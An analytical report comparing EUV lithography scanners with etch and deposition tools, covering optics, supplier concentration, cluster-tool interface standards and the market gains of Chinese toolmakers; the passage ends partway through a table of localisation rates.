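Wang and colleagues also write that Chinese suppliers and their customers lack ways to tolerate faults and learn by trial and error. They want public facilities with advanced processes, where companies could develop and verify equipment. Naura's chairman, Zhao Jinrong, co-wrote the article, and his company would benefit from such facilities. But the request implies that he sees access to production wafers as one of the main things Chinese toolmakers lack.

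### Whether trials would erode the lead

If toolmakers learn by running wafers, a newcomer that gets enough wafers should catch up. Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, argued this on Chinese television in May 2026 alongside AMEC's Gerald Yin. He said domestic tools cannot improve without trials on production lines, and suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk.

A trial of that size would catch only common faults. If a tool ruins one wafer in 1,000, there is only about a 10% chance that the fault will appear in a run of 100. Slow drift and differences between chambers may also take months of production to show. Chang proposes larger batches later, and the newcomer would learn most from those, but the fab would also risk the most on them.

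Yin added that even the largest toolmakers' new systems usually need two to three years of tuning when leading fabs first install them. His company would benefit from more trials, but if he is right, incumbents lose part of their lead with each generation. A newcomer that joined a chipmaker's development work at the start could then do much of its learning at the same time as Lam, though it would have less experience to draw on and would need a chipmaker willing to include it.

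Better software might also reduce the value of an engineer's experience. Kanarik and colleagues compared engineers with algorithms in a simulated etch-development task, and the engineers did better in the early stages. Combining engineers and algorithms cut the experimental cost of finding a recipe by about half, according to *EPreNet*, a later paper on predicting etch shapes. The saving on real wafers could be smaller than in the simulation. Lam developed the method, and incumbents can use such tools on far more data than a newcomer has.

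Market shares suggest that the lead of established toolmakers can shrink, at least where customers have reason to try new suppliers. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese companies gained eight percentage points of the world market for dry etch tools and went from 2% to 7% in deposition, though these gains may not include the hardest steps. TSMC has no export controls pushing it towards new suppliers, and in normal times any wafer it uses to test a newcomer's tool could go through one that already works. During a severe shortage it might accept more risk to get extra etchers, but each wafer lost in a trial would also be worth more.

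## How an EUV scanner and a process tool compare as machines

An etcher's hardware may be fairly ordinary if much of the machine's difficulty lies in the process it runs. People who call the EUV scanner a different kind of machine claim that its hardware is at the limit of what anyone can build. That claim is strong for the scanner's mirrors and for the way its parts depend on each other, but weaker when the comparison covers everything a fab has to buy instead of one machine.

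### Why the light causes so much trouble

A formula called the Rayleigh criterion sets the smallest feature a scanner can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

The width of the smallest feature a scanner can print, called the critical dimension (CD), is k1 × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus, and k1 covers the rest of the process. With k1 at 0.3, a DUV scanner with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35 prints features about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV scanner, with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, reaches about 12 nanometres, and ASML's newer High-NA model, with an NA of 0.55, reaches about 7.

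Most of the difficulty of building an EUV scanner comes from its use of 13.5-nanometre light, which almost every material absorbs. The beam has to travel through a vacuum because air absorbs it, and the scanner needs mirrors instead of lenses because glass does too.

### Firing a laser at tin droplets

ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how an EUV scanner's light source works. A generator sends tiny droplets of molten tin through a near vacuum, and a powerful laser hits each one. The tin becomes a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light, which the machine collects and sends into its optics. The latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second.

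PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding*, a compilation of facts about the company, gives the droplets' speed as 70 metres a second. At that speed they are just over a millimetre apart, and the laser fires every 17 microseconds. A source running all day would fire at more than five billion droplets.

Brendan Reagan of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that the carbon dioxide lasers that drive today's EUV sources are only a few per cent efficient. He thinks thulium-based lasers could be five to ten times more efficient. His colleague Jackson Williams hopes a new laser could work with most of the existing machine, but it would have to fit in without disturbing anything else. If they are right, the laser is one of the more replaceable parts of a scanner.

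In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it says builds on 25 years of engineering. Brighter light exposes each chip faster, so ASML, which makes its own sources but buys its mirrors, can raise the power to print more wafers with each set of mirrors. Heat limits the power, because a mirror that absorbs 40% of a 1,000-watt beam takes in 400 watts.

### Mirrors that lose most of the light

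A single polished surface reflects almost no EUV light, so Zeiss builds each mirror from more than 100 layers of alternating materials. Each boundary reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce one another if every pair of layers is about half a wavelength (6.8 nanometres) thick. Depositing these layers requires much tighter tolerances than depositing most films on a wafer.

Even these mirrors each absorb roughly 40% of the light, and a scanner has six of them, Larry Melvin of the chip-design software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. After six reflections, less than 5% of the light is left. The reticle in an EUV machine is also a reflector, and if it absorbs as much as a mirror, less than 3% of the light reaches the wafer.

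Small flaws in the coating therefore compound from one mirror to the next. A rival whose six mirrors each absorbed 45% would get about 40% less light to the wafer than Zeiss's mirrors allow. It would have to build a much stronger source or accept a much slower scanner, though a slow scanner might still be adequate.

The mirrors' shape matters as much as their coating. By a common rule of thumb, an image stays sharp if the errors in the distance the light travels average less than a fourteenth of its wavelength. For EUV that is just under one nanometre for the whole optical system. If six mirrors contribute equally and their errors are independent, each can add about 0.4 nanometres. Light travels to the mirror and back, so a bump changes the distance by twice its height, and the surface has to stay within about 0.2 nanometres of its ideal shape, less than the width of a silicon atom. The rule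 allows errors 14 times larger at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Chipmakers need more than a sharp image, so the true tolerance is probably tighter.

ASML states that Carl Zeiss SMT, its only supplier of optics, already limits how many lithography systems it can produce. ASML says it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended their exclusive arrangement. So the mirrors are probably the hardest part to get when building more units of an existing scanner.

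### Moving fast and landing on target

A scanner prints one rectangular area, called a field, at a time. It shines a narrow strip of light while the reticle and the wafer slide through the beam on platforms called stages. The optics shrink the reticle's pattern to a quarter of its size, so the reticle must move four times as fast as the wafer.

At 220 wafers an hour, the scanner has about 16 seconds for each wafer, including the swap to the next one. A wafer holds roughly 80 full-size fields, which leaves a fifth of a second for each. If scanning a field 33 millimetres long takes half of that time, the wafer moves at a third of a metre a second and the reticle at 1.3 metres a second. Both then brake and accelerate again for the next field.

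Each new layer also has to line up with the layers below it. Engineers call misalignment between layers overlay error. Overlay error and errors in feature width together produce edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should be and where it is. Heat makes overlay hard to control. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so a 300-millimetre wafer grows by 0.8 nanometres if it warms by a thousandth of a degree. The light heats the wafer, and a vacuum has no air to carry the heat away.

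The scanner measures and corrects as it runs. ASML points out that lithography is the only step that treats each chip on the wafer individually, so the scanner can adjust the exposure for each one. Separate metrology tools check the printed pattern and send corrections back to the scanner.

The parts of an EUV scanner correct for one another, so their makers have to design them together. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that Zeiss and ASML jointly develop the optics, their mountings, the measuring systems and the controls. The stage's required accuracy depends on how much error the software can correct, and the software needs sensors good enough to detect that error. A newcomer's scanner with excellent mirrors but a mediocre stage would probably print misaligned layers.

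Scanners can be difficult to reproduce even for the company that designed them. ASML still supports the PAS 5500, a DUV machine from the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines remain in use. Some suppliers have stopped supporting their parts, and the engineers who understood the machine are retiring. To keep the machines running, ASML has had to recover lost documentation, reverse-engineer components and redesign electronics.

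### An etcher beside it

An etch tool's hardware is a chamber with pumps, valves, gas controls, a power supply for the plasma and a temperature-controlled plate for the wafer. A deposition tool has most of the same parts, though some designs need no plasma.

Process tools treat the whole wafer at once. The resist already covers the areas that should stay, so an etcher does not need to locate each chip, project an image, move the wafer on a fast stage or align one layer to the next. The hardware can be simpler because the resist and the chemistry do the fine positioning. An etcher's main task is to keep conditions the same across the wafer and from chamber to chamber.

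The comparison supports the view that process tools are easier to design, but only until the chamber has to run a demanding recipe, because even a well-built chamber may etch a deep hole badly. A scanner has to be well built to print a fine pattern at all.

A smaller machine also lets a company build many variants and learn from each. Yin said in August 2026 that AMEC had developed 54 types of equipment, 26 of them plasma etchers, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). He said AMEC had more than 8,800 chambers on over 220 production lines, or about 40 a line. These are the company's own numbers, and one type may differ little from the next. ASML, by contrast, has two EUV platforms and introduced the first in 2013.

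### What the numbers compare

| | EUV scanner | Etch or deposition tool |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | About 80,000 to more than 100,000 | Several thousand to ten thousand or more |
| Suppliers | About 900 for all of ASML's products; one for optics | Several toolmakers, which share specialist parts makers |
| Price | €170–200 million; about €350 million for High-NA | Usually millions of dollars |
| Time | About 18 months to build | Six months or less from order to delivery in ordinary times |
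| Scale | 48 sold in 2025 | More than 8,800 chambers in use from AMEC alone |
| What it treats at once | One field | The whole wafer |

Almost every discussion of EUV cites the figure of 100,000 parts. *Semiconductor equipment lead times double* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, gives the estimate for process tools without attributing it to any toolmaker. Neither number comes with a definition of a part. A valve could count as one part or fifty, depending on whether the maker buys it whole.

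Part counts are also a crude guide to how hard a machine is to build. A car has about 30,000 parts, more than Huxiu estimates for an etcher, and factories build tens of millions of cars a year. The scanner is hard to build because a few of its parts must meet extreme tolerances and work together.

ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, but only about 900 provided parts and modules for its products, which include DUV scanners and measurement tools as well as EUV scanners. The other 4,200 supplied things that do not go into the machines, so the figure of about 5,000 suppliers for an EUV scanner, given by Wang and colleagues and many others, is too high. About 80% of ASML's bill of materials comes from outside the company, so copying ASML's own factories would give a newcomer only a small part of the scanner.

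heise online's *Lithography systems* gives the scanner prices. The machine's size is a problem in itself. Penn, in *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, a blog post by the head of the sourcing firm LightSource, says an EUV scanner travels in about 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks, and then has to be put together again at the fab.

The 18-month build time comes from PolicyRisk, a secondary source, and may include the wait for some parts. If it is about right, ASML needs space and staff for about 72 scanners at a time to finish 48 a year. To finish the 110 a year it had planned for 2028, it would need room for 165. ASML can shorten the wait by doing some of the final testing at the customer's site. Huxiu puts the normal delivery time for major chipmaking tools before the shortages of 2026 at six months, and gives three to four months for one Korean toolmaker. Build times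 may be shorter than these delivery times, unless the makers start before an order arrives.

Staffing also limits output. ASML says the engineers it needs are scarce and rarely found in other industries, so it trains its own. It reports that 52% of its employees, more than 22,000 people, have worked there for less than five years. Not all of them build scanners, but the company has been able to absorb newcomers quickly. Zeiss may find that harder, as Patel argues.

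### The whole fab needs more than one machine

Comparing one scanner with one etcher leaves out how many of each a fab needs. The fab in the earlier example starts 50,000 wafers a month and needs about 1,800 chambers for 300 process steps. At four chambers per tool and 5,000 parts per tool, that is about 450 tools containing about 2.3 million parts.

If the same fab prints 20 layers with EUV, it would need about seven scanners running without a break, containing some 700,000 parts in total. Both estimates ignore downtime, and the number of process steps is a guess. Even so, the fab's process tools probably contain more parts in total, and require more separate installations, than its scanners.

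The market for dry etch tools is also larger than the market for EUV scanners. At heise online's prices, the 44 standard and four High-NA EUV scanners that ASML sold in 2025 were worth roughly €9–10 billion, well below the $18.5 billion that CSET gives for dry etch tools in 2024. The etch figure includes tools for older fabs, so the comparison overstates how much etch equipment a leading-edge fab needs relative to EUV.

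On design alone, an EUV scanner is much harder to copy than a process tool. To equip each new fab, toolmakers would have to build hundreds of similar machines, which suits series production but takes a lot of parts and installation staff. ASML would have to build only a few scanners, but each one needs a set of mirrors that only one company can make.

### Why spending on research is a poor guide

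Research and development (R&D) spending as a share of sales is a poor measure of how hard a machine is to make, because it also depends on sales. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, the company spent €4.7 billion on R&D in 2025, or 14.4% of sales, compared with €4.3 billion, or 15.2%, in 2024. The share fell because sales grew faster than R&D spending, which rose by 9%, so the drop doesn't show that scanners became easier to design.

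R&D as a share of sales is even more misleading for small companies, where a high share can reflect heavy investment for growth or simply low sales. AMEC reportedly spends close to 30% of its sales on R&D, about twice ASML's share. But CSET's figures imply that AMEC sold roughly $0.9 billion of dry etch tools in 2024, and 30% of that is less than $0.3 billion. Even if its other products doubled its sales, AMEC's R&D budget would be only around a tenth of ASML's, and that budget would have to cover 54 types of equipment.

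Total spending is a better measure of effort, though it also has flaws. ASML's budget covers DUV scanners, measurement tools and software as well as EUV, but leaves out research that Zeiss and other suppliers pay for themselves. A company with little competition and high profits can spend more than a problem requires, while a newcomer can skip some of the dead ends that the leader paid to explore.

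A newcomer also has to match knowledge the leader built up over many years of R&D spending. ASML's R&D budgets from 2019 to 2025 total about €23 billion. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA have also spent heavily for decades, so newcomers face this gap in process tools as well as in lithography.

### The makers of valves, pumps and ceramics

Toolmakers buy many of their most demanding components, and some of these come from very few firms. The case for easy duplication is based on the number of toolmakers, so it does not account for this dependence on suppliers.

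Every etcher and most deposition tools need valves that open and close in a vacuum without leaking or shedding particles. Gas-flow controllers meter the gases, and dry pumps remove them without using oil that could contaminate the wafer. Ceramic parts hold and heat the wafer or line the chamber, where they have to withstand the plasma.

Huxiu names the leading makers of each:

| Part | Main makers | Concentration |
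|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high-vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Over 90% of the high end |
| Gas-flow controllers | Horiba (Japan), MKS (United States) and three others | About 85% for the top five |
| Dry pumps | Ebara (Japan), Edwards (Britain), Pfeiffer (Germany) | High, but no share given |
| Ceramic parts | Kyocera and Sumitomo (Japan), among others | High, especially in aluminium nitride powder and fine machining |

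The article gives no source for these shares and does not define the high end, so VAT might have a much smaller share of vacuum valves as a whole. The figures still suggest that the four markets are concentrated to different degrees. A market in which one firm has 90% scores at least 8,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, close to the 10,000 for EUV scanners. Five firms that split 85% equally would add only about 1,450. A toolmaker that cannot get enough flow controllers from Horiba can try MKS, provided that customers accept the change, but one that cannot get enough high-end valves from VAT may have no other supplier.

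A shared supplier makes joint shortages much more likely. Suppose three etch toolmakers each have a one-in-20 chance of missing their deliveries in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three miss their deliveries in the same year is one in 8,000. If all three rely on one valve maker that has a one-in-20 chance of a shortage severe enough to make them all miss their deliveries, that chance rises to at least one in 20.

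Many companies design and sell process tools, so fabs can still make them compete on price and performance. A new toolmaker can also buy good valves instead of inventing them. But the number of toolmakers is not a reason to think output could rise quickly. Huxiu reports that new capacity for precision parts takes two to three years to build, longer than the 18 months to two years for a fab, and that yields then improve slowly. Many parts makers were cutting capacity around 2023 and doubt that AI demand will last. Waits for some parts had lengthened by the spring of 2026.

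The parts makers' position resembles Zeiss's but is probably less severe. Zeiss makes EUV optics for one customer and one kind of machine. Valve makers supply many toolmakers, so adding capacity is less risky because other customers could use what one no longer needed. ASML says that parts for EUV systems are often so specialised that a second supplier would make no economic sense. That argument is weaker for a valve that goes into thousands of machines.

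Scanners need some of the same components as process tools. Silicon Canals lists vacuum equipment, sensors and control electronics among ASML's purchases. But there are few scanners, so parts makers could probably supply ASML from a small share of their output. A valve shortage would probably affect process tools more, and this is the most plausible way they could become the binding constraint even though each one is easier to build.

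### Which of these parts China can make

The shared suppliers are both a help and a risk for Chinese toolmakers. A firm such as AMEC could enter the etch market without first learning to make every component, because it could buy many of them. AMEC has more than 8,800 chambers in service, so it must have obtained valves, pumps and flow controllers in quantity, but that figure doesn't show where they came from.

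Chinese firms make some of these components. Naura's subsidiary Sevenstar Flow makes gas-flow controllers, and Kematek, in Suzhou, makes ceramic parts for chip equipment. These parts may not match those of the leading suppliers, and the difference may show only after months in a working chamber. Chinese firms look weakest in high-end valves, if VAT's market share is close to what Huxiu reports.

ASML also depends on China, because it uses magnets that contain rare earth elements. China restricted exports of some of these elements in 2025, then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML, which started preparing for such limits in early 2024, reports no material effect on its customers so far.

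Sales figures for Chinese tools do not show how much of each machine is Chinese. An etcher from Shanghai with a Swiss valve and a Japanese ceramic plate counts as a domestic tool when a Chinese fab buys it, but its maker still needs parts from foreign suppliers to build another.

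## Whether modular cluster tools and common standards let newcomers in

Toolmakers can buy much more than valves and ceramic parts from suppliers. Many etch and deposition tools are cluster tools, which connect several process chambers to one vacuum robot. The equipment around the chambers does much the same job for any process, so a company that is good at one process could in principle build a chamber for it and buy everything else. The industry has also had published standards since the early 1990s that are meant to let chambers from different makers fit the same tool. If the standards worked as intended, a newcomer could start with one chamber instead of a whole machine.

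### How a wafer moves through a cluster tool

A fab's transport system delivers wafers 25 at a time in a sealed plastic carrier to the load port, a shelf with a door at the front of the tool. A robot takes out a wafer, an aligner turns it to a known position, and the robot places it in a load lock, a small chamber that the tool pumps down to a vacuum. A second robot, working in a vacuum with the process chambers around it, carries the wafer from the load lock to the chambers and back. A controller decides the order of the moves and starts the recipe in each chamber. *ReflecSched* (2025), a paper on scheduling, describes a tool of this kind with five chambers around a two-armed robot.

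A cluster tool's chambers can all run the same step in parallel, or they can run different steps in series, with each wafer visiting several chambers. In *Capabilities and Vertical Disintegration in Process Technology*, an economist's case study of the industry, Langlois (1998) traces the design to a bottleneck. Chambers that took one wafer at a time could not keep up with the furnaces fabs were used to, which heated more than 100 at once. Toolmakers therefore mounted several chambers around a shared robot, and then found that they could run different steps in them. A wafer that stays in a vacuum between steps does not oxidise, so the fab can skip some cleaning. Applied Materials launched its Precision 5000 cluster tool in 1987 and had shipped 800 to 900 of them by 1992. About 40% ran steps in series.

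### When the robot sets the pace

Once every chamber is busy, a cluster tool finishes wafers at regular intervals. Zuberek (2001), in *Timed Petri Nets in Modeling and Analysis of Cluster Tools*, shows that each chamber has its own cycle, as does the robot, and the longest cycle sets the interval.

In a tool with four chambers in series, a robot that carries one wafer at a time makes five loaded trips for every finished wafer: one from the load lock to the first chamber, three between chambers and one back to the load lock. After each trip it travels empty to the next wafer, which brings the total to ten operations. *Evaluating the Impact of Process Changes on Cluster Tool Performance* (Herrmann, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 1999) uses five seconds per robot operation in its examples. At that speed, the ten operations take 50 seconds.

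A chamber that has finished its recipe waits 15 seconds for its next wafer. In that time the robot carries the finished wafer onward, goes back empty to the previous station and brings the next one. If the longest recipe takes P seconds, the tool therefore finishes a wafer every P + 15 seconds or every 50 seconds, whichever is longer.

| Longest recipe | Chamber's cycle | Robot's cycle | Wafers an hour | What sets the pace |
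|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 135 seconds | 50 seconds | 27 | Chamber |
| 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 50 seconds | 48 | Chamber |
| 35 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds | 72 | Both |
| 20 seconds | 35 seconds | 50 seconds | 72 | Robot |

Engineers call a tool process-bound when a chamber limits its output and transport-bound when the robot does. Shortening the recipe below 35 seconds does not increase this tool's output. The tungsten deposition tool that Herrmann and colleagues modelled, which has two deposition chambers and handles 20 wafers in a lot, behaves similarly. Each second of deposition beyond 40 adds ten seconds to the lot, because ten wafers pass through each chamber. But shortening deposition from 40 seconds to 10 saves only 35 seconds out of 1,040.

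Toolmakers can speed up a transport-bound tool with a robot that carries two wafers and can therefore swap a finished wafer for a fresh one in a single visit. In Zuberek's three-chamber example, this nearly halves the robot's cycle. It helps much less in a process-bound tool, where adding a second copy of the slowest chamber works better. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) also lists load locks among a cluster tool's major bottlenecks.

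According to *Petri Net Modeling and Wafer Sojourn Time Analysis of Single-Arm Cluster Tools* (Qiao, Wu and Zhou, 2011), robot moves usually take much less time than processing. Processing time should therefore limit the output of most tools, and a newcomer should lose little output by buying an ordinary robot from a supplier. For example, four parallel chambers growing the five-minute ALD film described earlier finish about 46 wafers an hour and leave the robot idle four-fifths of the time.

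The newcomer's own chamber matters much more, especially in series. If three chambers run 60-second recipes and the newcomer's needs 120 seconds, the whole tool drops from 48 wafers an hour to 27. Breakdowns also compound. Langlois calculates that each step in a six-step series must be 98.3% reliable for the whole tool to reach 90%. If one step were only 90% reliable, the whole tool would fall to about 83%. The controller's software also has to remove wafers promptly after some processes, such as low-pressure CVD, because the fab has to scrap any wafer that stays in the chamber too long.

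### How rivals of Applied Materials wrote a common standard

In 1989 Applied Materials had about 300 Precision 5000 machines in use, with some 1,000 chambers. Its competitors were much smaller, and Langlois (2004) writes in *Competition through Institutional Form* that none of them alone could offer a tool with several modules. On 30 March 1989, representatives of 11 companies met at a motel in Fremont, California. Lam Research and Novellus, a deposition specialist, sent their chief executives.

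At one of the group's meetings, the organisers asked which firms made robots, and nearly every company raised a hand. Langlois explains that each had to develop its own wafer handler, though many would have preferred to buy a cheap, compatible one if it had been available. This duplicated work did not improve anyone's etching or deposition.

The group named its project the Modular Equipment Standards Architecture (MESA). The work began with the physical joint between a chamber and the wafer handler, including the size and shape of the opening, its height above the floor and the reach of the robot's arm. That May, at a workshop held by Sematech, a research consortium backed by American chipmakers and the US government, Applied offered to open up the Precision 5000 design as a rival standard. Applied argued that customers had already proved its design in production, while MESA was writing rules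 in the abstract. MESA's supporters answered that standards are always abstract and that their members had plenty of experience with customers.

Applied's machine was also a poor candidate for technical reasons. One central controller ran everything, and the chambers had no computers of their own. MESA wanted each module to have its own computer and piping, so that a user could replace one without disturbing the rest. Applied would have had to redesign the Precision 5000 to allow this.

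In September 1989 the MESA group joined SEMI, partly because it feared an antitrust suit, and became the Modular Equipment Standards Committee (MESC). Applied already belonged to SEMI, so it could now vote on the standards. In June 1990 it voted against the mechanical standard, arguing that the robot's size and reach would reduce reliability. In 1994 it agreed to follow the committee's communications standard, but observers did not expect it to adopt the mechanical one.

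### What the standards fix and what they leave open

SEMI (1991) published the mechanical standard as E21. It sets the plane where a module joins the rest of the tool and the height at which the robot hands over a wafer, for wafers up to 200 millimetres across. SEMI states that "no requirements are imposed on the module content", which covers everything else inside the chamber. A companion standard, E22, reserves space inside each module for the robot's arm, and SEMI later extended it to 300-millimetre wafers. E26, from SEMI (1992), keeps neighbouring modules around a central robot from obstructing each other.

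The software standard for modules, E38 (SEMI, 1995), defines how the modules inside a cluster tool exchange messages about moving wafers, running processes and handling errors. The industry uses a separate family of standards, SECS/GEM, for messages between the tool and the factory. SEMI's *Information and Control* lists three of them: E4 for sending messages over a serial cable, E5 for their content, and E37 for sending them over a network. E30, or GEM, sets out how a tool should behave towards the factory's computer.

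Fabs began moving to 300-millimetre wafers in the late 1990s. A full carrier of these wafers weighed seven to nine kilograms, so fabs needed machines to move it. SEMI added standards for managing carriers (E87), tracking wafers (E90) and organising jobs (E94), and reports that compliance became mandatory for equipment makers. E1.9 gives the dimensions of cassettes for 300-millimetre wafers. E84 covers the signals that a transport vehicle and a load port use to hand over a carrier, according to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E84*.

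These rules give a newcomer more work in one respect. For 200-millimetre wafers, fabs connected each tool to the transport system. Silicon Semiconductor reports that for 300-millimetre wafers, they made the toolmaker responsible for the whole front end, including the load port, its robot and its software. MCADCafe's *1,000th SEMI Industry Standard Marks 40+ Years of Microelectronics Innovation*, which reproduces a SEMI press release, says a purchase order for a chipmaking tool cites 25 SEMI standards on average. A new company has to meet all of them before it can sell anything, but it can read the specifications and design to them without a competitor's permission.

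| Part of the tool | What the standards fix | What the toolmaker has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Cassette dimensions and hand-over signals | Air flow and cleanliness |
| Robot | The space its arm may enter, and the level of the wafer | Speed, accuracy and how few particles it sheds |
| Process chamber | The joint with the rest of the tool | Plasma source, gas delivery, temperature control and wall materials |
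| Software | The form of the messages | The recipe, and the adjustments that keep the chamber steady |

E38 includes software services that let a module and its controller agree on how to transfer a recipe, but these services don't check whether the recipe works.

### What happened to open cluster tools

Some small firms used the MESC standards much as supporters had hoped. In 1992 CVC Products, a company in Rochester, New York, announced a cluster tool that combined components from seven other companies. The standards let CVC sell a complete tool before it could make all the parts itself. By 1994 it was supplying everything except the wafer-handling robot and the module controllers.

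A closed platform offered suppliers worse terms. A module for a closed platform has only one possible buyer, so the work of adapting it is worth little if the relationship fails. Applied contracted with a small firm, Peak Systems, for a rapid heating module for its platform. Peak sued, alleging that Applied had taken its technology and kept the firm too busy to serve anyone else. In 1993 a California court awarded Peak $420,000 for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets.

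But the open market did not fill with small specialists. Langlois puts the market for modular cluster tools at over $1.5 billion in 2003, with Novellus holding 48.5% and Lam 33.2%. The market for other cluster tools was $7.8 billion, though this included lithography clusters that work in ordinary air and have no MESC standards. Applied still had 84% of sales in PVD and 55% in CVD, but only 27% in etch, behind Tokyo Electron and Lam.

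The open tools continued to grow. Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor cluster tool market standards divide* puts 2005 sales of what it calls flexible tools, which follow the strictest MESC rules, at $2.7 billion, compared with $12.5 billion for the rest. All the companies selling flexible tools except Novellus, Lam, ASM and Tokyo Electron had revenues under $50 million. So small companies could enter the market, but few seem to have grown large this way.

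Langlois contrasts cluster tools with personal computers, whose parts came from so many makers and improved so quickly that ordinary PCs eventually outperformed specialised workstations. He argues that cluster tools did not develop the same way because toolmakers and chipmakers have to tune each tool together, and because someone has to take responsibility for the whole machine when it stops working. No independent companies emerged to assemble tools from the best available modules and guarantee the result, as some people had hoped. Novellus, Lam or the chipmaker usually did this instead, and Novellus and Lam could offer their own chambers.

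*Tool-to-Tool Interface Standardization* (Van der Meulen, Petraitis and Pannese, 2008) reports that toolmakers had saved money by adopting the standards for carriers and load ports but had not widely adopted E21, E22 or E26, which left little of the original plan in place. Van der Meulen worked for BlueShift Technologies, which made wafer-handling systems and would have gained from more standardisation. The paper also seems to conflict with Silicon Semiconductor's report that Novellus, Lam and ASM had moved to the MESC standards. They may both be right, since Langlois notes that companies followed the standards "in whole or in part". For example, a toolmaker could use the standard opening and still sell only its own chambers on its own platform.

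SEMI's records also support this. SEMI withdrew E26 in 2004 and E38 in 2007, and lists E21 as inactive, although it revised that document as late as 2015. The idea of an open platform lasted longer than the committee's version. Klawender and Bluck, of the equipment maker Intevac, proposed a "universal platform" that would accept the best chamber from any maker. It would still have needed chamber makers willing to sell through another company and a fab willing to accept the combination.

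### What a newcomer gains

The standards remove some of the engineering unrelated to the process. A newcomer can concentrate on one type of chamber, buy a robot and a front end, and connect the result to any fab's transport system and computers. This makes an adequate tool cheaper to develop and lets a company put more of a small research budget into the chamber.

Modular tools and common standards give a newcomer no advantage in the process itself. Langlois observes that engineers have to requalify a cluster tool, at least in part, even after adding a few new modules. He thought this would still be cheaper than changing to a completely new set of tools, but a fab won't change a module unless it expects a better result.

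Valves are a useful test of how far common dimensions can open a market. Before the standards, each cluster tool used its own valve design, and VAT dominated the business. Langlois reports that a standard valve then emerged, two American firms took business from VAT, and prices fell sharply. If Huxiu's figure of over 90% is right, VAT nevertheless dominates high-end vacuum valves today. Fabs may have trusted VAT's valves more than cheaper ones that fitted the same opening.

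Established makers may have gained at least as much as newcomers. Novellus and Lam both outsourced the manufacture of many modules, and Lam went from 4,300 employees in 13 buildings in 2001 to about half as many in four buildings. Novellus told investors that outsourcing gave it "the flexibility to increase capacity as needed". Clear boundaries between modules make outsourcing easier, because a subcontractor can build and test one module without the rest of the machine. They should help established makers produce more units, as long as the subcontractors can expand.

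### Scanners use the same standards

If SEMI's rules for 300-millimetre fabs bind all equipment makers, they bind ASML too. Its scanners have to fit into the same automated flow of carriers and report to the same factory computers as etchers do. A company building a rival scanner could follow the published standards for both, but they would not help it make the mirrors, the light source or the stages.

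MESC also tried to standardise an interface inside the machine, between the robot and the chamber. This worked to some extent because a chamber can do its job almost independently of its neighbours. A company with an excellent etch chamber could offer it for someone else's cluster tool, or put it on a platform it had bought. The main parts of a scanner depend much more on one another, and ASML and its suppliers agree on the interfaces between them privately and can change them with each new model. Anyone who developed an excellent EUV wafer stage would have no published interface to build to and, for now, only one possible customer.

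## How close Chinese etch and deposition tools have come

Most of the recent evidence on how far a newcomer can get in etch and deposition comes from China. Chinese toolmakers' sales have risen quickly since 2019, and estimates of their share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025 range from about a fifth to a third. Sales are a weaker guide to the tools' quality, because export controls and government purchasing rules lead Chinese fabs to buy domestic machines they might not otherwise choose.

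### Shares of the world market

CSET calculated each country's share of the equipment market from revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights, a research firm that fills the gaps with public information and modelling.

| Tool class | China's share of world sales, 2024 | Change since 2019 | Largest supplier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etch | 11% | Up 9 points | United States, 59% |
| PVD | 10% | Up 9 points | United States, 86% |
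| CVD | 7% | Up 6 points | United States, 78% |
| ALD | Under 1% | No gain | Not given |
| Lithography | Close to zero | Negligible | Netherlands, 79% |

A few companies account for most of this. Naura's share of dry etch is about the same as AMEC's, and Piotech gained four points of CVD share, nearly all in 2023 and 2024. The American share of all deposition barely changed over the five years, while Japan's fell by about as much as China's rose.

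Part of the rise reflects a boom in Chinese fab building. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report from the investment research firm Bernstein, estimates that Chinese fabs accounted for 26% of world spending on wafer fabrication equipment in 2019 and 41% in 2024. A toolmaker that sold only to Chinese fabs and kept a constant share of their orders would have increased its world share by more than half. Chinese toolmakers' world share of dry etch grew about fivefold, so most of that gain must have come from winning a larger part of Chinese orders.

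World revenue share is also a lagging indicator, according to CSET, and as with Naura's PVD tools, it does not show which steps the Chinese etchers perform or where they were sold. It leaves out machines that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, so it may miss some of what Huawei and its partners have made. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm that Tom's Hardware describes as widely linked to Huawei, showed about 30 tools, including some for etch and deposition, at a trade fair in March 2025.

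Rankings by sales can also mislead. Naura's 2025 revenue was well below KLA's, although Tom's Hardware reports that Naura ranked ahead of KLA that year as the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) gives forecasts for Naura's 2025 revenue of at most about $7.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that KLA sold $4.01 billion of equipment and services in China in its 2025 fiscal year, or 33% of its total, which implies total revenue of about $12 billion.

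### Why published localisation rates disagree

The localisation rate is the share of tools in Chinese fabs that comes from Chinese makers. Estimates for 2025 range from 21% to 35% overall, and they differ more for individual types of tool.

| | Industry association figures | Figures in Tom's Hardware, partly from Ijiwei | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment | 35% | About 35% | 21% |
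| Etch | Over 40% | 50–60% at mature nodes | 31% (dry etch) |
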